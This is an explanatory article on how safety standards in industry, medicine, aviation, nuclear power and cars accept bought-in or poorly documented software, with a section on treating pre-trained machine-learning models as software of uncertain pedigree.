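# Commercial off-the-shelf and uncertain-pedigree software in safety-critical systems, and what carries over to learned components

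## Why safety standards treat bought-in software separately

Software is safety-critical if its failure can injure people or do serious damage. Examples include the code that controls a car's anti-lock brakes, times a pacemaker's pulses or shuts down a nuclear reactor. Companies that make such systems work to technical standards, which for software consist largely of rules about development. Engineers must write down requirements, review designs against them, test the code and control every change. An assessor later relies heavily on the records of this work to decide whether the software is fit for use.

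Much of the software in a finished product never went through that process. A manufacturer may buy an operating system, download a communications library and reuse a routine from an older machine. The integrator, the organisation that builds such components into a system and answers for its safety, may not know how they were developed and may have no right to find out. *Off-The-Shelf Software Use in Medical Devices*, from the US medical regulator, the FDA, states that a device maker using off-the-shelf software generally gives up control over the software's life cycle but keeps the responsibility.

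### COTS and SOUP

Commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) software is software that a supplier sells or offers to a general market and did not build for the system that uses it. American procurement rules define the term more narrowly. According to a summary by Green Hills Software, a vendor of embedded operating systems, a COTS item must be customarily used outside government, sold in substantial quantities and supplied to the government unmodified. Software of uncertain pedigree, or of unknown provenance (SOUP), is existing software, whatever its source, whose development process or safety properties are unknown or inadequately documented.

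Many components, but not all, are both COTS and SOUP. A free library that volunteers publish without design documents or test records is SOUP, and also COTS in the broad sense. A commercial operating system is COTS but not SOUP if its vendor hands over the requirements, designs and test results. A control program that a company's engineers wrote twenty years ago, and whose documentation has since been thrown away, is SOUP although no one ever sold it. According to NASA, software from other government projects usually comes with its source code and with test and analysis results, so reused code is not always obscure.

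Industries use these terms differently. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), a report for Britain's nuclear safety advisers, treated "COTS" and "software with an uncertain pedigree" as two names for much the same thing. The medical software standard IEC 62304 defines SOUP as generally available software that was not developed for use in a medical device, or older software that lacks adequate development records (definition reproduced by the consultancy Innolitics). A well-documented off-the-shelf operating system is therefore SOUP too. Keeping the terms separate is still useful because an integrator can sometimes obtain a supplier's development records by contract, but only if someone kept them.

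### Random failures and systematic faults

Valves and relays fail mainly from physical causes such as corrosion and wear, so a manufacturer can count failures over many units, estimate a failure rate and fit a spare where the rate is too high. Software instead fails because of systematic faults, which are mistakes in specification, design or coding that cause a failure whenever their triggering conditions occur. A spare copy does not help because it contains the same mistake and will fail under the same conditions. Littlewood and colleagues extend the point to modern microprocessors, which are so complex that their failures also tend to come from design faults.

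A tester also can't reason from one result to the next as a structural engineer can. A bridge that has carried ten tonnes will very probably carry eight, but a program that handles one input correctly may fail on another that differs by a single digit, and there are usually far too many possible inputs to try them all. Repairs are hard to judge for the same reason. Littlewood and colleagues recall a change to American telephone switches that looked too small to need testing but contained a fault that brought down long-distance service on the Eastern seaboard for several hours.

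### Integrity levels, and the turn to process

A standard still has to express how dependable a function must be. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs), and a function's level rises with how much risk it has to remove. For a function in continuous use, each level corresponds to a band of dangerous failures per hour. The table gives the bands from the standard's 1998 edition, as reproduced in *Software safety* (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010), and converts each upper limit into years of continuous operation.

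| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Upper limit, as one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | about 11 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | about 110 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | about 1,100 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | about 11,000 years |

For functions that act only occasionally, when something calls on them, the standard has a parallel scale of failures per demand.

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, uses its own scale of automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A, the least demanding, to D. Engineers assign the level by judging how badly a hazard could injure someone, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how easily the driver or others could avoid harm. For software, the ASIL determines how rigorous the development has to be, but it does not set a failure rate for the program to meet. ASIL letters do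 not correspond one-to-one to SIL numbers.

The rate is left out for a practical reason. According to Habli and colleagues, statistical testing before release can generally demonstrate software failure rates of only 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ per hour, which falls short of even the least demanding band in the table by a factor of ten. They cite a 1991 estimate by Butler and Finelli that 114,155 years of testing would be needed to establish a rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour, the order of reliability sought in civil aviation where a failure could be catastrophic.

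Standards committees therefore turned to the development process, which they could prescribe and inspect. IEC 61508 calls for more rigorous methods at higher SILs. DO-178B, the aviation standard of the time, set more objectives and more independent checking for more critical software, and warned users against inferring a failure rate from the result. Nuclear engineers have made a similar move. *Software Certification in Nuclear I&C Components* (2022), from the Swedish energy research body Energiforsk, explains that some traditional ways of quantifying reliability do not work for software, so attention shifts to justifying the development process.

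Habli and colleagues criticise this substitution because they see a large gap between following a good process and producing a program that achieves the required integrity. They cite two other safety engineers, Felix Redmill, who argues that the methods attached to each SIL rest on value judgements, and John McDermid, who found no good evidence that the methods for higher levels yield lower failure rates, though he did not regard his assessment as conclusive. *The Use of Formal Methods* also objects that people ultimately care about the software, not the procedure behind it. Even the critics accept that process records have some value, because test results and proofs deserve more trust when they come from careful work. But if even complete records cannot prove that a program is safe, gaps in the records of a bought-in component do not prove that it is dangerous, and an integrator may reasonably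 look for other evidence.

### The safety case, and the gap in it

All such evidence goes into the safety case, a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It connects each claim about the system to the tests, analyses or design features that support it.

Bishop, Bloomfield and Froome give a small example in *Justifying the use of software of uncertain pedigree (SOUP)*, a summary of research for Britain's Health and Safety Executive. DUST-EXPERT is a program that advises factories on the safe handling of explosive dusts. Its safety case had to show, among other things, that the program carried out the specified explosion calculation, that the results were accurate enough and that failures were unlikely to go unnoticed. The target was SIL 2, which here meant a probability between one in a thousand and one in a hundred that a consultation would give a dangerous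 result.

DUST-EXPERT ran on Microsoft Windows, and its developers wrote its rules in a commercial version of the programming language Prolog. Their main evidence for both products was a large user base and the suppliers' track records, so they considered what would happen if each one failed. If Windows failed, the user would see a crash or a frozen screen and would know not to rely on the answer. A fault in the Prolog system was more worrying because it could produce a wrong answer that looked right. To guard against this, the developers used static analysis (examination of the code without running it), acceptance tests and enough statistical testing to support the one-in-a-thousand figure. The interface also repeated the user's entries on the screen so that corrupted data would be visible. The argument about Windows works because DUST-EXPERT is an advisory tool used at a desk. It would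 not work for a computer steering a car, where a freeze is itself dangerous.

If the developers had written everything themselves under a SIL 2 process, the process records would have supported the whole program. They had no such support for the bought-in parts, and this is the central difficulty with existing software. Littlewood and colleagues thought it might be extremely difficult, or impossible, to show afterwards that a component was adequate if its developers had not followed the relevant standards. The integrator may have no access to the documents. Where documents exist, they may be too thin to check the code against, and then somebody has to write the specification and design description retrospectively and carry out the analyses as though the software were new. NASA's *SWE-027* requires a project to plan, before procurement, how to verify and validate off-the-shelf software to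 the same level as software it develops itself.

That leaves the integrator with two options, which Bishop and colleagues describe. One is to gather other evidence, from tests, analysis or field experience, that the component will fail rarely enough. The other is to accept that the component may fail and design the system so that the failure does no harm, for instance by isolating the component or checking its output. Most real arguments, including DUST-EXPERT's, combine the two.

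### Why integrators use such components anyway

Developers buy in software to save money and, often more pressingly, time. Bishop and colleagues note that for some systems, mass-market components may be the only way to finish in a practicable time. Operating systems, communications software and databases need specialist knowledge that a maker of braking systems or infusion pumps is unlikely to have, and Electronic Design's *Clear SOUP And COTS Software Can Reliably Serve Safety-Critical Systems* argues that writing them in-house for a complex product would add risk as well as time. Energiforsk observes that digital measuring instruments are often more accurate than the analogue ones they replace and offer more diagnostics. It adds that versions without software may no longer be on sale and a purpose-built instrument may cost too much, so sometimes there is no real choice.

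There is also a safety argument for using bought-in software. A component with many thousands of users meets conditions that no test team would think of. The users report failures, the supplier corrects the faults, and the program becomes more reliable. Bishop and colleagues expect this of small, stable programs that started out well made and whose suppliers diagnose and fix faults promptly. The argument is weaker for a product that keeps gaining functions, because each major release brings new faults that few people have had time to find. Experience under one set of conditions may also be a poor guide to reliability under another.

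The chief hazard is that the component is usually a black box. The integrator can see its inputs and outputs but has little idea which conditions its developers considered or overlooked. Open-source code is a partial exception, though reading the code may not reveal what it was meant to do. A second hazard is that a product made for a general market often contains functions the new system does not need, which a team writing for one purpose could have left out. These can interfere with the functions the system does need, for example by using up memory or starting a task at the wrong moment.

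### Learned components

A learned component is a software component whose behaviour comes mainly from training on data. *Extending SOUP to ML Models When Designing Certified Medical Systems* (Stirbu, Granlund and colleagues, 2021) proposes handling other firms' models as SOUP and describes the usual training steps. Developers collect data and divide it into portions for training and for checking. They choose a type of model and the settings that govern its training. The training program then repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers (sometimes billions of them) that determine which output follows from which input, until the outputs match the right answers in the training data closely enough. Finally, the developers check the model on different data.

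An engineer can, in principle, compare a conventional program's code with a written requirement, line by line. For a learned component, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the data specify correct behaviour, and that specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. The model may also learn the wrong pattern from the examples it does get. One system for telling bears from dogs relied on whether there was snow in the background.

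The National Academies explain that safety between training examples rests on an assumption of smoothness, meaning that an input between two examples should get a response between theirs. Similar reasoning works for bridges, but engineers learned long ago not to trust it in software. Faults in learned components are also systematic, so two cars with the same model weights have the same faults, and adding a second copy of the model to each car would not help.

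Learned components are often pre-trained models, which one organisation trains and another integrates. The integrator may use the model as it is or train it further on its own data. Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, describe developers who load a model from a public hub with a single function call, much as they would a software library. In the 323 open-source projects they studied, some developers had added further models to test the ones they already used, a motive the researchers did not find for ordinary libraries. Documentation that might answer doubts about a model is often sparse. *AIBoMGen* (2026) argues that users have difficulty finding out where, how and on what data a model was trained, and proposes a verifiable record of the training step.

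Further training can add more organisations to a model's supply chain. A university may release a model, a company may retrain it for street scenes, and a supplier may adapt that version to a particular camera. A weakness in the university's model can survive both later stages. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) documents developers loading potentially vulnerable models without checking, in their own code, that they have the intended file or that nobody has altered it.

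Missing records are an old problem that a cooperative supplier can sometimes solve. The incomplete specification, however, comes from learning itself. With a complete training history, the integrator could see how the weights came about, but not what the model will do with an input unlike any in the data. A carmaker that trains its own pedestrian detector has every record and still faces that uncertainty, while one that downloads a detector usually has both problems.

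## How industrial, medical, aviation and nuclear standards accept existing software

An integrator who wants to use an existing component must convince someone outside the project that it is acceptable. In general industry this is usually an independent assessor, while medical devices, aircraft and nuclear plants need a regulator's approval. All four sectors permit existing software, but they differ in how much of the missing development history the integrator must reconstruct and what other evidence can replace it.

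### Three routes in IEC 61508

The current edition of IEC 61508-3 (2010), the software part of IEC 61508, gives an integrator three ways to justify an existing component in a safety function: show that its developers followed the standard, show that it is proven in use, or assess it afresh even though its development did not comply. A template for assessors from the 61508 Association (2023), an industry body, lists the evidence to look for and calls for the integrator to defend the choice of route with both figures and reasoning.

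Whichever route the integrator takes, the component needs a safety manual. The manual identifies the exact version, describes the hardware and software it runs with, and states the assumptions on which its safe use depends. It also lists outstanding faults, explains how the component handles errors, and gives the rules the integrator must follow. Evidence for these claims can come from the supplier's records, or the integrator can produce it. Without this evidence, the component cannot be used in a safety-related system.

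Compliant development is the easiest route to check because the supplier already has the records, and often a certificate from an independent body. But a certificate covers only a particular release in a particular setting. An integrator might have a certificate for release 4.1 of an operating system but plan to ship release 4.3, or might need network code that the certificate doesn't cover. Assessors therefore compare the release number, hardware and build tools on the certificate with those of the new product.

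A proven-in-use claim relies on the component's recorded field history. The integrator has to show how many copies have been running, for how many hours and with what faults. Throughout that period, the supplier must have kept the component under configuration management, which records exactly what each release contains. The operational profile, meaning the distribution of inputs and conditions the component meets in service, has to be similar in the old and new uses. The integrator then compares the failure figures with those for the required SIL and states how much confidence the data support.

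The 2010 edition refers the reader to a different part of IEC 61508 for the detailed conditions, but that part covers hardware and whole systems and excludes software. The International Electrotechnical Commission dealt with this anomaly in a separate specification, TS 61508-3-1 (IEC, 2016). It requires the integrator to document every combination of inputs, order of execution and timing that will occur in the new use, and to show that each occurred in the old use with the same relative frequency. The hardware and the pattern of demands must be identical. Even then, the claim can reach only SIL 1 or SIL 2.

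A routine that sets a fan's speed from the positions of two switches could probably meet these conditions. IEC acknowledges that this could be hard to demonstrate where the inputs are analogue or include a clock signal, and suggests dividing the inputs mathematically into groups. Grouping helps if the component responds the same way to every input in a group. Nobody knows in advance where such groups begin and end for a learned component that takes camera images as input.

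Voting on the third edition of IEC 61508-3 closes on 13 November 2026, according to Genorma's catalogue entry *IEC 61508-3 ED3*, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* predicts publication in early 2027. The new edition includes the conditions of TS 61508-3-1 and adds requirements for components that must support SIL 3 and SIL 4, which the 2016 specification did not cover.

Assessment of non-compliant development is for components that have neither compliant records nor enough hours in service. The integrator writes a full requirements specification for the component in its new role, as precise as the one for a new component at the same level. The component must also have a design specification detailed enough to check against those requirements, and engineers must review and test all the code. They then identify every credible way the component could fail and provide a defence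 against each. They can remove, disable or partition off any functions the product does not need, or test extensively to show that those functions cause no interference.

This work becomes more demanding as the integrity level rises. At SIL 3, the 61508 Association expects a specification in precise notation, with evidence that it covers the system's safety requirements completely. At SIL 4, it expects a formal method, in which engineers write and check the specification mathematically. Reviewing all the code also requires the source code, which many commercial suppliers will not release. A reviewer could read the program that runs a learned component's model, but most of the behaviour comes from the weights.

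### Medical devices: the SOUP clauses of IEC 62304

IEC 62304 relies much less on a component's history. According to Stirbu and colleagues, its design and coding rules do not apply to SOUP, and the manufacturer instead takes on duties that concern the component's role in the device. Some of these duties depend on the software's safety class. Software is class A if its failure could not create an unacceptable risk once safeguards outside the software are taken into account, class B if the possible harm is a non-serious injury, and class C if the possible harm is a serious injury or death.

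To choose the class, the manufacturer assumes that the software will fail and considers only the consequences. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy for device makers, complains that manufacturers tend to overlook that this assumption applies only to classification.

Suppose a ventilator maker buys a library to decode messages from a pressure sensor. The maker first writes down what the library must do and how well, for instance that it must decode each message within five milliseconds and reject damaged ones (clause 5.3.3). It then specifies the processor, memory and operating system that the library needs to work properly (5.3.4). The maker's development plan must cover how engineers will integrate the library with the rest of the software and test the combination (5.1.5).

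The plan for risk management must also cover the library (5.1.7). Engineers might consider what would happen if the library kept returning an old pressure reading, and add an alarm that sounds when the reading stops changing. The maker also checks the supplier's published list of known faults for any that could contribute to a hazard (7.1.3). OpenRegulatory's *IEC 62304:2006 Mapping of Requirements to Documents*, a template for device makers, assigns this duty to classes B and C only. When the library changes, the maker analyses whether the new version creates new hazards or defeats an existing safeguard (7.4.1 and 7.4.2). A register lists every SOUP component in the product.

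These clauses are a small part of the standard, although Stirbu and colleagues warn that they can involve considerable work. None of them requires the ventilator maker to find out how the supplier wrote or tested the library. Manufacturers quite often go further voluntarily and examine the maturity of the supplier's engineering, security threats and licence restrictions. The clause on known faults is the weak point, because a supplier that publishes no list gives the manufacturer nothing to evaluate, and a short list may mean either a good product or a supplier that does not keep track of faults.

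IEC's *Amendment 1*, added in 2015, introduced separate requirements for a manufacturer's own legacy software, which was designed before the current version of the standard. The manufacturer reviews field experience, compares its records with those the standard requires and fills the gaps that matter for risk. It then gives its reasons for continuing to use the software.

The 2006 text with this amendment is still current. The Johner Institute reported in July 2026 that the committee had received nearly 1,500 comments on its 2025 draft of a replacement, was preparing another draft and might not publish the new edition before 2029. *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025), from the certification body NSF, describes a draft that replaces the three classes with two levels, merging B and C.

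### The FDA's guidance on off-the-shelf software

The FDA is more interested in how the supplier worked, at least for riskier devices. Its guidance, issued in 1999 and last revised in August 2023, is not binding, but it describes what the agency expects in a manufacturer's application. It sets two levels of documentation. The Enhanced level applies if a software flaw could create a hazardous situation with a probable risk of death or serious injury. The manufacturer has to assess that risk before counting any risk controls. The Basic level applies to everything else.

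At both levels the manufacturer answers six questions about each off-the-shelf component:

1. What is it, down to the version and patch number, and why is it appropriate for this device?
2. On what hardware, and with what other software, will the manufacturer validate it?
3. How will the manufacturer make sure that users install and configure it correctly?
4. What does it do in the device, and what other software does it connect to?
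5. How does the manufacturer know that it works?
6. How will the manufacturer keep track of it?

The answer to the fifth question should include test results from both the supplier and the manufacturer, and a current list of known bugs. For the sixth, the FDA describes an ideal device that checks at start-up whether it has the right software and, if not, warns the operator and shuts down to a safe state. The application also includes an assessment of the component's risks.

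The FDA recommends that the application cover the supplier's development methods only at the Enhanced level. The manufacturer must then assure the FDA that the methods were appropriate and sufficient, and that somebody will continue to maintain the component. At the Basic level, the manufacturer keeps this information in its own design files, and the FDA may ask for more during its review. A supplier unwilling to show its records to a customer can submit them confidentially to the FDA in a master file. A maker of a high-risk device could therefore comply with every SOUP clause in IEC 62304 and still lack information that the FDA recommends.

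### Aviation: previously developed software and service history

By default, aviation authorities expect bought-in software to meet the same standard as new software. DO-178C, which replaced DO-178B in 2011, gives airborne software a level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. Level A software has to satisfy 71 objectives, Level B 69, Level C 62 and Level D 26. COTS software has to satisfy the objectives for its level, and if its records are inadequate, the company applying for approval has to supplement them.

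DO-178C calls existing software "previously developed software", whether the applicant bought it or wrote it. The work required depends on what has changed. The applicant can reuse approved software unaltered on another aircraft with little extra work if that aircraft's safety assessment does not require a higher software level. If the compiler or processor changes, the applicant must repeat part of the verification, because the same source code may behave differently. If the code itself changes, the applicant must analyse what else the change affects.

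Most COTS software is harder to accept because its records never met the objectives. The applicant has to upgrade what DO-178C calls the development baseline by evaluating the existing records against the objectives and producing whatever is missing. Engineers may reverse engineer a design description and requirements from the finished code. A specification derived this way may reproduce the code's mistakes, so somebody still has to check it against what the aircraft needs.

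An applicant can also propose service history as an alternative way to satisfy some objectives. The applicant has to show that the version in service was known and controlled, that the software was used in much the same way as it will be in the new aircraft, and that operators reported problems reliably enough for an absence of reports to be evidence that few occurred. DO-178C does not set a required number of service hours. The applicant proposes how much is sufficient, given the software level and the safety objectives, and the authority has to agree.

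Air traffic control centres rely far more heavily than aircraft on commercial computers, operating systems and databases, so DO-278A, the counterpart of DO-178C for ground systems, has its own guidance on COTS software. It uses six assurance levels, from AL1, the most demanding, to AL6. The buyer plans how it will justify using a COTS product and, before acquiring one, compares the product's capabilities and available records with the objectives for the assurance level. For each shortfall, the buyer proposes another way to meet the objective, such as additional testing, service experience or a restriction on which functions the system may use. After acquisition, it tracks the supplier's releases and problem reports. DO-278A makes choosing the product part of the safety work, whereas a team that starts with DO-178C's rules on upgrading often already has the product and is looking for a way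 to approve it.

### Nuclear plants: dedication and the two legs

American nuclear operators use commercial-grade dedication, which federal regulations describe as an acceptance process that gives reasonable assurance that a commercial item will perform its safety function. In that respect, the item then counts as equivalent to one made under a nuclear quality assurance programme. The operator or a specialist firm first identifies the item's critical characteristics, which are the properties on which the safety function depends. It then verifies them by testing and inspecting the item after delivery, surveying the supplier's quality controls, inspecting at the factory, or reviewing the item's performance record, and often combines these methods.

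The procedure suits valves and relays, whose critical characteristics an engineer can mostly measure, but it is harder to apply to software. In 1996 the Electric Power Research Institute, the American utilities' research body, issued guidance that added a group of characteristics called dependability, which includes reliability and built-in quality. Tests on delivery cannot fully establish these, so anyone dedicating a digital pressure transmitter also has to examine how the manufacturer developed the device's software and dealt with faults. In 2022 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission endorsed, with some clarifications, an industry method that uses accredited IEC 61508 certificates as evidence of dependability.

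British regulators require two kinds of evidence, which engineers there call the two legs. The first is production excellence, for which the supplier has to show good design practice, quality assurance and a test programme that checks every function. The second is independent confidence-building, in which a team with no connection to the supplier examines the finished product, the process behind it and the test programme. If the production leg has weaknesses, the operator adds measures to compensate for those specific weaknesses. *Justification of an FPGA-Based System Performing a Category C Function*, by Guerra and Sheridan, sets out the rules as they stood in 2012, and the regulator kept both legs when it reissued its principles in 2014.

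Requirements are much less demanding for less important functions. British practice divides safety functions into Categories A to C, with C the lowest. In Category C, good commercial practice, some evidence about the development process and compliance with international quality standards typically satisfy the production leg. Commissioning tests, data on prior use and evidence about the manufacturer's pedigree may be enough for the confidence-building leg.

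Engineers sometimes have to work out for themselves how to apply the rules. Guerra and Sheridan worked on replacing a monitoring system at a British nuclear power station, where a plug called a gag regulates the coolant in each of a reactor's fuel channels. If vibration makes a gag knock against the opening around it, the gag may eventually break and the channel may lose coolant. The new monitor used field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits engineers configure with a kind of code. Its function was in Category C, but the only international standard for such chips in nuclear plants was for Category A and was too strict to apply directly. Guerra and Sheridan therefore combined requirements from several standards, weighting each requirement by how burdensome it was and how directly it helped to show that the monitor behaved correctly.

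For commercial instruments at higher levels, the production leg requires a very cooperative supplier. *Research papers*, from Adelard, the British safety consultancy where Guerra and Sheridan worked, summarises a 2019 paper on assessments of two transmitters made by the American firm Emerson, one at SIL 3 and one at SIL 2. Emerson answered more than 300 questions and handed over more than 150 archived documents for each product. A large instrument maker with nuclear customers may think this worthwhile, but a supplier may not if nuclear plants are a tiny part of its market.

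Standards Norway's *IEC 61513:2026* (2026) lists a third edition of the general international standard for nuclear control systems, which replaces the 2011 text.

### The Adelard study and its evidence profiles

In 2001 Adelard proposed a more general procedure for integrators to justify SOUP within the framework of IEC 61508. Bishop and colleagues, who described the DUST-EXPERT safety case, developed it for the Health and Safety Executive. It was never binding. Adelard's *Reports* explains that the work represents its authors' opinions, not necessarily the Executive's policy, and that the Executive offered it as an illustration of a principled approach.

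The safety case develops in five stages. The preliminary safety justification sets out what the system must do to be safe, without reference to any technology. For DUST-EXPERT, it left out speed of response because a person consulting a program about dust hazards can wait for the answer.

In the architectural justification, the integrator compares designs, some with SOUP and perhaps one without any. For each design, the integrator works out how every component could fail dangerously and plans either a defence or further evidence. The choice between designs depends partly on the cost of getting that evidence and keeping it up to date for the life of the system. The developers of DUST-EXPERT included their tools in this analysis. They used a commercial program to automate tests of the user interface, and because it might have missed failures, they also tested by hand and the Executive ran its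 own tests.

The implementation justification then reports whether the planned tests and analyses gave the expected results. If they did not, the integrator may need to gather more evidence, change the design or limit how people use the system. At the installation stage, the integrator sets up procedures for reporting and handling faults. These procedures matter more for SOUP than for in-house software because the integrator may be unable to correct a fault and may have to work around it. The operational justification records whether the system is safe in service, drawing where possible on fault reports from the component's other users. When DUST-EXPERT moved to a new version of Windows or of its programming tools, the developers were to justify the change and present the results of the statistical tests again.

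For each component, the integrator also compiles an evidence profile that summarizes what is known about its safety. The profile covers test results, analyses of the product and its development process, and experience in earlier applications. It can include certificates from independent bodies and the component's size, stability and time in use. Some of this is black-box evidence, which requires no knowledge of the component's internals, and some is white-box evidence, such as source-code analysis. Bishop and colleagues think that black-box evidence may often be adequate but that source-code analysis may become essential at higher integrity levels.

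An organisation that keeps to a few components can reuse their profiles and add to them with each project. Bishop and colleagues recommend trying new or updated components in low-integrity applications first, so that a record exists before anyone proposes a more demanding use. They also warn that filling the gaps in a profile can be expensive compared with buying a product built to the relevant standards. Comparing designs before choosing a component is therefore the most useful feature of the procedure, because an integrator who discovers the cost of the evidence only after building the system around a particular operating system has few good options left.

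### Can evidence about the product replace evidence about the process?

Each of these procedures involves a judgement about how far evidence of what a component does can make up for not knowing how it was developed. If Redmill and McDermid are right to doubt the methods attached to each SIL, the process records that a COTS product lacks would be evidence of uncertain value. Because of these doubts, McDermid proposed in *Software Safety: Where's the Evidence?* (2001) that developers should argue from evidence about the software itself and the particular ways it could fail, rather than from compliance with a list of techniques.

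Guerra and Sheridan reached a similar view in their nuclear work. Adelard developed a method called Cogs for commercial industrial controllers whose suppliers will not provide enough information to assess compliance. According to Adelard's summaries, the integrator makes a fixed set of claims about the component's behaviour, including its functionality, performance and reliability, and supports them with whatever evidence suits the product. Much of this evidence may be information the supplier already publishes.

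In his 2020 thesis *Enhancing Current Software Safety Assurance Practice to Increase System Mission Effectiveness*, sponsored by Britain's defence laboratory, Standish adds that accepting only process evidence can exclude technically good solutions. He built a tool that helps assessors combine their judgements of different kinds of evidence, using fuzzy logic, a way of calculating with imprecise ratings. After trying it on defence case studies, he concluded that varied evidence could achieve a level of compliance equivalent to a full process-based approach. Because the tool relies on assessors' judgements, this result concerns how confident experts can reasonably be and does not establish that software accepted this way fails as rarely as software developed to the full process.

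Defenders of process evidence can reply, with good reason, that evidence about the product is limited. Habli and colleagues pointed out that testing before release generally cannot demonstrate the failure rates that the SILs require. Records of careful design and review are at least relevant to the parts of a program that no test has exercised. Guerra and Sheridan accept that searching the product for known types of weakness can refute a safety claim but cannot be its only support, because nobody can show that the search covered every type.

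Product evidence also depends on process. A million hours of field experience are weak evidence if the supplier cannot tell which version was running, and a test result applies only to the build tested. This is why the proven-in-use route in IEC 61508 requires continuous configuration management, even though its purpose is to accept software without full development records.

The arguments for replacing process evidence altogether and for treating it as sufficient are therefore both weak. At low integrity levels, tests and field experience can come close enough to the target to provide most of the evidence needed, and rejecting a well-tested component because it lacks paperwork may lead the integrator to write a worse one. At high levels, neither kind of evidence reaches the target alone. The British nuclear requirement for both is the most defensible approach at those levels, although it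 excludes any component whose supplier refuses to cooperate and for which the integrator cannot find adequate compensating measures.

### The sectors compared

The table sets out the main differences. The third column matters most for an integrator whose supplier will not share its records.

| Rules and edition | What the integrator must provide | Are the supplier's development records needed? | How demands rise with risk |
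|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508-3 (2010; third edition in preparation) | A safety manual, plus evidence for one of three routes | Yes for compliant development; other routes need release records or a detailed design and source code | Stricter specification and checking at SIL 3 and 4; TS 61508-3-1 limits proven-in-use claims to SIL 1 and 2 |
| IEC 62304 (2006, amended 2015) | Requirements, operating needs, integration tests, risk analysis, review of known faults, change analysis, a register | No | Class A is exempt from some duties, including the review of published faults |
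| FDA guidance (2023) | Answers to six questions, a risk assessment and test results | Assurance about development methods, in Enhanced applications | Enhanced level where death or serious injury is a probable risk |
| DO-178C (2011) | Evidence for every objective at the software's level | Yes, but the applicant may reconstruct them or propose service history for some objectives | From 26 objectives at Level D to 71 at Level A |
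| DO-278A (2011) | A plan, an assessment of the product before purchase, and another means of assurance for each shortfall | Wanted, but other evidence may fill gaps | More objectives towards AL1 |
| US commercial-grade dedication | Verification of each critical characteristic | Usually some for digital items, through a survey or an accepted certificate | Applies to commercial items in safety-related use; the item's complexity and safety function determine the depth |
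| UK nuclear principles (2014) | Production excellence and independent confidence-building | Yes, with compensating measures for weaknesses | From commercial good practice in Category C to searching independent analysis in Category A |

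## How automotive standards accept existing software

No authority has to approve a car's software against ISO 26262 before the car goes on sale. The standard is not law, and type approval does not require it, according to ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guide from the German electrical manufacturers' association. In practice, compliance is hard to avoid because most contracts with electronics suppliers require it, and under German liability law a carmaker may have to pay for damage if it cannot prove that it used state-of-the-art methods. The integrator therefore has to convince its customer and a safety assessor, who must be more independent of the development team as the ASIL rises. ZVEI adds that nobody has established a qualification scheme for these assessors, so the industry relies on their experience and reputation.

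*Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8: Supporting processes* (ISO 26262-8:2018, the current edition) offers two ways to accept existing software. Clause 12 lets an integrator qualify a component after its development, and clause 14 lets the integrator argue that a component is proven in use. A supplier without a customer can also write a component to ISO 26262 by assuming what a future car will require. Engineers call such a component a safety element out of context.

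### Qualification under clause 12

Qualification suits a finished component that the integrator will use unchanged. The integrator needs a specification that covers the component's required functions, interfaces and configuration, its reaction to abnormal conditions, the other software it depends on, and its known faults and their workarounds. Tests must cover these requirements in normal operation and when something fails, and the component must have no known error that could cause it to violate a safety requirement. At ASIL D, the integrator also measures structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests exercise, to judge whether the tests are complete.

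The integrator must also show that the component's developers followed a process based on a suitable national or international standard, which need not be ISO 26262. Someone then confirms that the results are valid for the intended use.

A library of mathematical functions fits these conditions well. A tester can calculate the square root of a number independently and compare it with the library's result. The function stores nothing between calls, so the order of the tests does not matter, and its specification might fit on one page. A component with thousands of functions that affect one another is much harder to qualify, especially if its developers never wrote down the requirements.

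The condition about process also excludes much useful software. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) notes that an integrator may use open-source modules if their developers followed the necessary safety standards, but that work on automated vehicles often relies heavily on open-source libraries whose developers did not follow ISO 26262.

### The proven-in-use argument

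Under clause 14, field experience replaces some development evidence. The integrator describes the candidate component and analyses its field data and any changes to it or its conditions of use. The standard requires more field data at higher ASILs. If the argument succeeds, the resulting credit lets the integrator omit some safety activities for the component. The integrator still has to integrate the component into the new car and test the combination.

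The route works best for parts that a carmaker carries over from one model to the next. A carmaker that has fitted the same door-lock controller for six years knows which software version each car contains, and its dealers report failures. The route works poorly for a library downloaded from the internet, because other users run different versions in different products and have no duty to report failures to the carmaker.

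### Safety elements out of context

The developers of a safety element out of context follow ISO 26262 but do not know the final system, so they invent a plausible one. They write down assumed safety requirements, each with an ASIL, and develop the element to meet them. They also record assumptions of use, which are conditions the customer must fulfil. A supplier of network software might assume that the processor can stop one program from writing to another's memory. Both sets of assumptions go into a safety manual. ZVEI lists microcontrollers, communication software and components built to AUTOSAR, a common architecture for automotive software, as typical examples of such elements.

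The customer then has to compare the assumptions with the real car. ZVEI's guide analyzes a steering-column lock, which must never engage while the car is moving. The lock's software receives the car's speed from another computer over the vehicle's network, and a false reading of zero could lock the steering at speed. If the lock's maker buys network software whose assumed requirements reach only ASIL B, but the lock needs ASIL D, the software is unsuitable unless the maker adds a safeguard. The safeguard in ZVEI's analysis is to accept a speed of zero only if the message has the correct sequence number and checksum.

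The supplier develops the element with several possible customers in mind, so it usually contains functions that a particular customer does not need. The supplier regards these functions as qualified features, but in the customer's safety-related product they are unspecified code. ISO 26262 accepts deactivating this code. ZVEI notes that engineers on aviation projects may have to remove it, which creates a special version that no longer benefits from qualification across many projects. An automotive customer can instead monitor the program's flow as it runs, measure coverage to confirm that the application calls only the intended functions, or have the compiler leave out unused library functions.

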